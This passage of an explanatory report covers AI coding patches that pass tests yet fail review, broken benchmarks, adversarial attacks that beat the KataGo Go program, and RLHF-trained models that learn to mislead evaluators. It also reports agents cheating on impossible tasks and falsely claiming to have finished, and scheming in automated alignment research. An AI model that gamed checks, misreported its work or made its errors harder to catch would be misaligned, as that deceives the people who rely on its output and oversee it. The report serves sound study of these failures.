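The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved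 on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

Yu and colleagues' results help to separate refusals for functional errors from refusals for poor quality, because their tests don't check style. The tests found errors in 15% to 20% of passing patches, while METR's corrected figures imply that maintainers would refuse about 42%. If the error rate were similar in METR's three projects, functional errors would account for up to about half of the refusals and poor quality for most of the rest. This comparison is rough because the agents differed and even the stronger tests will have missed some errors.

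METR notes that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers would usually run the tests themselves, but in the study they could not, and knew only that the patches had passed. METR also told them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, which favoured the models. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the corrected gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

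The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and there appears to be no published repeat with 2026 models. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was not significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best available at their release. Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects progress to close even large gaps quickly, according to The Decoder. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many patches by current models maintainers would refuse, but it does show that maintainers can refuse many patches that pass the tests.

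### Tests that reject correct solutions

Benchmark tests also reject patches that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling* summarises the audit behind this decision. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one implementation, and others checked for features the description never mentioned. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, according to Wu and colleagues.

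The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are more likely than others to be faulty. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the audit gives no rate for the other 362. The faulty tasks may still affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If such cases are more common, the maintainers' scores should be higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

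OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The tasks come from real software projects and can be too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required class names (labels programmers choose for parts of their code) that an agent could only guess or remember from training.

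SWE-Bench Pro's tests are also too lenient. When Yu and colleagues strengthened them for 150 tasks, agents' scores fell by 16 points on average. The two kinds of error can cancel out in a benchmark score. Let $a$ now be the share of patches that are correct, $\beta$ the share of correct patches that fail the tests, and $\alpha$ the share of wrong patches that pass. The score is then

$$s=a(1-\beta)+(1-a)\,\alpha .$$

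With $a=60\%$, $\beta=15\%$ and $\alpha=22.5\%$, the score is 60%, the same as the true share of correct patches. But 15% of the patches that pass are wrong, and 22.5% of those that fail are correct. The score would be fine for estimating how capable the agent is, but the test results would often mislead a developer deciding whether to use a particular patch. Anyone who strengthens a test suite therefore has to check that it still passes correct alternatives, just as the car wash questions had to be paired with versions that lacked the constraint.

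### What projects merge

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Ordinary reviewers have less reason to look closely, and they sometimes merge changes that don't match their descriptions.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examines 438 pull requests by AI agents that were meant to restructure code without changing what it does. Projects merged 322 of them. The researchers checked the code before and after with *static analysis* tools, which inspect a program without running it. One of these tools, Pylint, reports poor style and likely errors. Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable Pylint results, 129 (54%) added at least one new warning, although 73 of these also removed old ones. The most common new warnings were about long lines and missing documentation,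 which have little bearing on whether the code works. Twenty-seven merged pull requests triggered new warnings from a security tool, mostly about risky coding practices. The study did not compare these pull requests with human-written changes, which may add just as many warnings.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes written by coding agents, provides better evidence of functional failure. The researchers measured 30 merged fixes and found that nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. Nearly half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

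Reviewers may trust a change too easily because it comes with tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% had no explicit check of the result or only a weak one. A test without a check passes as long as the code does not crash. The classification is based on the form of the code, so it may miss some indirect checks.

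Studies of agents' code after merging have mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured how often projects reversed a merged change within 90 days. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often, while three other agents did not differ measurably from people. The two studies' results are compatible because a project can fix a faulty change without reversing it. Neither study can count errors that nobody has noticed.

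Refusals in real projects are also hard to interpret, because a low merge rate does not by itself mean that an agent writes faulty code. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 AI-written bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem, and in 9.2% the project had automatically closed the request for inactivity. Only about 39% had failed tests, were wrong or incomplete, or would not build or deploy.

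### Reviewing more code in the same time

AI agents produce code changes faster than people can read them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of 239 practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Suppose a team reviews 20 changes a week, a tenth of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. The team then merges 0.6 wrong changes a week on average. If it has 50 changes to review and hurried reviewers catch only half of the wrong ones, it merges 2.5, more than four times as many, even though the AI's error rate hasn't changed.

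Reviewers respond by deciding which changes deserve a full review. Those whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not refuse changes just because AI wrote them, but they looked for a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who answers questions and will take responsibility afterwards. The last two are probably the most useful, because an agent can produce a convincing explanation and a set of tests with little effort. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complained that polished AI-written code is harder to review and that they often cannot find out why it was written that way.

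Some maintainers dismiss changes on sight. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. It found 62 from January 2026 and 335 from July. Most maintainers gave no reason, and some said only that the change looked AI-generated. Judging code by its appearance saves time, but maintainers who do so will sometimes reject a correct change. Only 76 of the projects had any such labels, and two of them accounted for 42% of the labelled pull requests, so part of the increase may reflect a few projects adopting the label.

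For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 there in July and August. Developers described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now paid more attention to design and purpose, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This could help reviewers catch errors that tests miss, if they still have time to look for them. Half also said reviewing had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding.

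Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up. AI review may still help, because the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to try it. Only 9% of the invited developers gave usable answers, and all of them worked for one company.

The effect of skipping review is uncertain too. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed AI-written and human-written changes in 182 projects. AI-written code needed about 6% more maintenance later for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes that nobody had reviewed. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not explain the whole difference.

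## Superhuman Go programs beaten by an opponent trained against them

A faulty code change can stay in a project for years if nobody uses the input that makes it fail. An attacker searches for such inputs deliberately. Some of the clearest evidence of what that search can find comes from Go, a board game in which programs have beaten the best human players since 2016.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

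### How KataGo chooses moves

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search then tries out promising moves, likely replies and the replies to those, and applies the network to each new position. Each position it examines counts as roughly one *visit*. The search rates a move by averaging the network's estimates over the $N$ positions $x_i$ it has examined after that move,

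$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v(x_i),$$

where $v(x_i)$ is KataGo's estimated chance of winning from $x_i$. More visits usually lead to better moves, because the search may find that a move the network favoured loses a few turns later.

KataGo learned by playing a huge number of games against itself, a method called *self-play*. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes this as a feedback loop in which the search plays better than the network alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network.

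Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that the best KataGo network of 2022 was already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move. A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of KataGo's lead today. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points, in each game. He chose the handicap because, he said, humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). KataGo's lead over the best human may therefore be smaller than many people assumed, but it is still the clear favourite in an even game between good players.

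### Training an adversary against a fixed victim

Wang and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2022, trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played only against a KataGo network, the *victim*, which did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search predicted the opponent's replies with the victim's network, whereas a self-play program uses its own. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they did not need to read its internal numbers. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

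The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against the victim playing without search, by getting the victim to pass while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules KataGo was using. Those rules gave the victim no credit for areas that still contained a few of the adversary's stones, although human players would normally have agreed to remove them. When the researchers barred the victim from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

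They repeated the training against this protected victim and found a more serious attack, the *cyclic attack*. The adversary induces the victim to build a large group of stones in a loop around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it. The victim has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. Results against the ordinary victim show that the attack works equally well without the rule about passing.

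| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 83%. But ten million visits is far more than anyone uses in practice, and takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. In the 2026 match, KataGo considered 26,000 variations per 20-second move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

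For most of a losing game, the victim typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the loop. Someone watching KataGo's estimate would get no warning until it was too late, even though a person who knows about the attack can easily see it coming.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so it isn't simply a stronger program than KataGo. It
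 beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no single rating can rank the three. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's recorded games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Shin, a far stronger player, needed a two-stone handicap in his favour to win by ordinary play. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other top programs. The trained adversary itself transferred less well, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

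### Why years of self-play did not reveal the flaw

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness. The *average error* in use is, as before, $R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)$, which weights each failure by its frequency. If $X$ is the set of inputs an attacker can submit, the *worst-case error* is

$$R_{\max}=\max_{x\in X}\ell(x).$$

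The worst-case error ignores frequency, so a single failing input is enough to make it 1.

Self-play training reduces KataGo's average error over the positions that arise when it plays itself. If a fatal loop arose by chance in one such game in 100,000, learning to handle loops would change the result of at most 0.001% of games, and almost any other improvement would help more. But an adversary that could bring about such a loop in 97% of its games would win those games through the same flaw. Robotaxi developers will eventually see rare situations if their cars drive enough, but more self-play may not produce the positions an adversary would choose, because both players are trying to play well.

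Self-play also rarely corrects the network's errors about the loops that do arise. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a loop as safe, the side that could capture the loop will rarely try, and the game then won't reveal the error.

Wu also attributes the error to how eyes work in groups that form loops. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is probably false, and will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, because the stones around two apparently false eyes stay connected through the rest of the loop. People find this odd at first but usually understand it once someone explains it, while a network that has seen very few loops keeps applying what works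 for ordinary groups.

The search formula shows why more visits help so little. If the network misjudges a loop in nearly every position before the capture, almost every term $v(x_i)$ in the average is wrong in the same direction. The search detects the danger only when it reaches the capture, and it gives few visits to a rescuing move that the network rates as unnecessary. With millions of visits, it reaches the capture far more often, which fits the adversary's lower win rates in the table.

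For a game, it is useful to treat the opponent's whole way of playing as the input. Let $L(v,u)$ be the probability that program $v$ loses to opponent $u$. The worst case is then

$$L_{\max}(v)=\max_u L(v,u)\;\ge\;L(v,a)$$

for any particular adversary $a$. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but an adversary that wins often gives a lower bound. A program's *exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent gains compared with playing against a perfect player. If the players draw lots for the colours and no game can end in a tie, a perfect player loses at most half its games, so the exploitability is $L_{\max}(v)-\tfrac12$. An adversary that wins 97.3% of such games shows that it is at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50. KataGo's results against professionals could not have shown this, since professionals do not play like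 the adversary.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

*Adversarial training* means adding attacks to the training data so that the system learns to withstand them. Ideally, it would minimise $L_{\max}(v)$, but developers can train only against a set $A$ of attacks they already have. They therefore minimise

$$\max_{u\in A}L(v,u)\;\le\;L_{\max}(v).$$

The left side can fall to nearly zero while the right side stays close to 1.

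KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits. The adversary still used a loop but built it slightly differently.

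In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether more thorough defences would hold. They mainly wanted a program that does not lose through blunders a human would avoid, and that no adversary trained with little compute can beat. They did not require it to have no weaknesses, which is unattainable in a game this complex.

The first defence was KataGo's own, which added a year or more of training and more loop positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds, in each of which they trained the victim against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final victim lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had seen, as long as it used some search.

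For the third defence, the researchers built a program around a *transformer*, which can relate any two points on the board directly, and trained it by self-play. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so Wu had suggested that it might learn a local rule that fails for large loops. The researchers estimate that the new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

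| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
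| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing. It would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids.

Adversarial training made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that the attack that won 65% against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits. Against the KataGo of 2022, the original adversary had won more than 27% even at ten million visits. Still, training the adversary from the last of the nine rounds took only 26% as much computing power as the victim's whole training, and the separately trained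 adversary took less than 5%. Within the nine rounds, however, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the victims to resist them.

The successful loops differed in size, shape and the stones inside them. A person who can defend against one of these loops can defend against the others. The networks learned to handle the loops in their training data without learning to defend against loops in general.

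Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining explanation. But networks can acquire the weakness without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 of the original adversary's games. They put the probability of a successful attack at 70% for a convolutional network and 24% for one that also had transformer layers. Fatal loops are presumably rare in human games too, and their rarity in the training data would explain the results of both studies. The lower figure is encouraging, but the adversary had trained against KataGo, and one trained against the transformer network might do better.

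### KataGo since 2024

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since then. In an interview on the All Things Go podcast, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training data includes many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Two or more groups may be racing to capture each other, with different numbers of eyes and free points, and there are far too many combinations to cover by hand. He expects that the network will always fail on some unusual loop.

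KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights, which is a claim about average strength. There appears to be no published attempt to train a new adversary against them, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built became strong but remained vulnerable. Shin's match does not help show whether cyclic attacks still work. He concentrated on securing territory in the deciding game, according to The Korea Times, and nothing in the reports suggests that he tried such an attack.

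### From Go programs to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, the program plays far better than people, and the original attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner. If straightforward defences fail even in Go, they are unlikely to suffice for systems that accept any text. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they may not share the weaknesses of a program trained mainly by playing itself.

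The distinction between average and worst-case error applies to language models whatever caused the loops. A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording. Let $T(q)$ be the set of all rewrites of question $q$ that leave the correct answer unchanged, including versions with an irrelevant sentence added. The worst-case error on the question is then

$$R_{\max}(q)=\max_{t\in T(q)}\ell(t).$$

Suppose a model scores 95% on a benchmark however the questions are worded. That score doesn't show how often an attacker could make the model fail by rewording a question. If the model fails on the same 5% of questions in every wording, the attacker can make it fail only on those. If its errors are independent from one wording to the next, it answers all of 20 rewordings correctly for only $0.95^{20}\approx36\%$ of questions, and an attacker who can try all 20 will find a failure on the other 64%.

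Even without an attacker, a model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, as GPT-5 did with the car wash question. Irrelevant text is not always harmful, and the clause that Li and colleagues tried on Llama 4 Scout made no difference. That result is evidence about irrelevant text that users add by accident, but only weak evidence about a clause that someone has selected from thousands because it makes the model fail.

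*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a way to measure this difference in models that continue a sequence of board-game moves. At each turn, an attacker makes the legal move most likely to lead the model to reply with an illegal one. For comparison, a second opponent makes random legal moves. If the model makes illegal moves much more often against the attacker, a test with random games would overstate how well it has learned the rules.

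A similar test of meaning-preserving rewrites would be harder to run. A program can immediately check whether a move in a board game is legal, but someone has to confirm that each rewritten question still has the same answer. Otherwise, the search will find questions whose meaning has changed and count correct answers to them as errors.

Additional search lowered the adversary's win rate against KataGo without eliminating the flaw. More computation when answering may likewise help language models somewhat. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo's search to methods by which a language model considers alternatives or reviews its own answer. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), attackers who targeted language models' safety training and adapted to the defence still succeeded part of the time against every defended model.

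## Language models trained on approval and the evaluators they mislead

The Go adversary found KataGo's weakness because it was rewarded for winning during training. A language model trained with rewards for its evaluators' approval can find their weaknesses in a similar way, even if no one intends it to.

Developers often cannot write down what makes an answer good, but people can often recognise a good one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to this observation. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, fitted so that

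$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers }y_1\text{ to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}} .$$

Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. The wrong answer's fitted score is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, and training pushes the language model towards it. The procedure does not record which answer was correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a theory of how one such bias, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user, teaches the model to agree with false statements.

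Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A=c\,t+(1-c)\,f .$$

Training on approval can raise $A$ by raising $c$, as the developers hope, but it can also do so by raising $f$.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

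Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests (34 per problem on average). The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

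For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators instead. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

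People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, which was typically about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
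|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

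The evaluators' error rate is $c(1-t)+(1-c)f$. If $c$ and $t$ stay the same, a rise in $f$ increases the error rate and approval by the same amount. In the programming task, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, as would be expected if the whole gain in approval came from wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' final error rate was above 50%.

The evaluators were still careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and false acceptance rose much less.

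The wrong outputs had changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before training, a model might argue for one option and end up defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to read them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

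### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues described their procedure as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training, the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

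The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional, because real raters have no time to check a long document, and that training software often cuts inputs short. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice. This is a serious omission because the study's main claim is that the effect arises under ordinary conditions. The size of the effect in question answering is probably a poor guide to the effects of commercial training.

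However, the criticism does not overturn the result, because the critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, so that $c$ and $f$ both rise, and only a test with human evaluators would reveal this. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. Although the training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

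*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead.

### How review changes the mix of errors

Ordinary review changes which errors remain, even without any training. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 contain ordinary errors and 5 contain subtle ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the ordinary errors and 30% of the subtle ones, which leaves 2 and 3.5. Subtle errors were 20% of all errors before the review and are about 64% afterwards. Their odds relative to ordinary errors have risen sevenfold:

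$$\frac{5}{20}\times\frac{1-0.3}{1-0.9}=\frac{1}{4}\times 7=\frac{7}{4}.$$

The review is still well worth doing. If the reviewer approves all 75 correct outputs, the share of wrong ones falls from 25% to about 7%. But while the first reviewer caught 78% of the errors, a second with the same abilities will catch only about 52% of those left, or none if the two tend to miss the same things.

Now suppose the developers train the system on the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer always approves correct outputs, so training encourages correct answers to questions the system is able to answer. On questions it cannot answer, training encourages subtle errors, because the reviewer approves 70% of them and only 10% of ordinary errors. Before this training, the reviewer accepted 5.5 of the 25 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 22%. If training made all 25 errors subtle, the reviewer would accept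 17.5 of them, or 70%.

This would also explain much of the disagreement about question answering. A model that cannot see the relevant part of the passage can gain approval only by arguing better, while a model given the whole passage can gain more by being right. The effect should therefore be strongest on tasks at or beyond the limit of what a model can do, which are often also the hardest for people to check.

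### The argument about AI-written research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to alignment research by AI agents. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One proposal is to have each generation of agents help establish that the next is safe by estimating the probability that it is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

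The reason is that such research includes what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem is not one of these, but deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable model is. They expect agents' errors on such tasks to be harder to spot than human researchers' errors:

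- Training on human feedback leaves the errors that people tend not to notice.
- Agents may make mistakes no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby revealing the test to the model they are examining.
- Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same errors.
- They will produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Their arguments may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow.

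Shared errors matter most when someone combines many results. Imagine ten papers, each of which makes it twice as likely that a model is not scheming as that it is, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$ to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and the papers show nothing. The probability of scheming is then

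$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.5\approx5\% ,$$

about fifty times higher, although no single paper contains a mistake.

In most sciences, later work would expose the false assumption. In this case, people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

### Which premises have evidence

There is good evidence that agents misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

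The premise that training selects for errors that people miss is based on Wen and colleagues' experiment and similar ones. These experiments used small models and gave evaluators a few minutes, whereas a research reviewer may have days and far more expertise.

Evidence on whether models make the same errors is mixed. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for effective votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, this corresponds to an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44. But in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71, while all the systems together caught 93. Different models therefore catch many of each other's misses. In all seven errors that every system missed,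 Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

The comparison with human research is the least tested part of the argument. Human-written papers also pass review with errors in them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers on AI and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of the flagged issues and confirmed 263. The claim that AI errors are harder to spot remains a prediction, because no study appears to have given the same reviewers human-written and AI-written research with known errors in both. The point about arguments beyond human understanding concerns systems that may not exist yet.

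Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment research because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That record is a fair reason to expect people to judge correctly whether an experiment was sound, but a weaker reason to expect them to judge correctly what it implies for a system nobody has deployed.

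### Rewards that a program can check

If human approval is an unreliable reward, developers can use an automatic test where one exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) present *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* partly as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues. In that study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and public benchmarks determined which methods worked. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

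The reward still has to measure what people care about. Agents that optimised a single benchmark produced no general improvement, and people had to choose and validate the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was automatic too, but it checked only two easy tests. Models trained on the full set of tests misled evaluators far less. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with research questions for which nobody has a full set of tests.

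### AI-assisted critique

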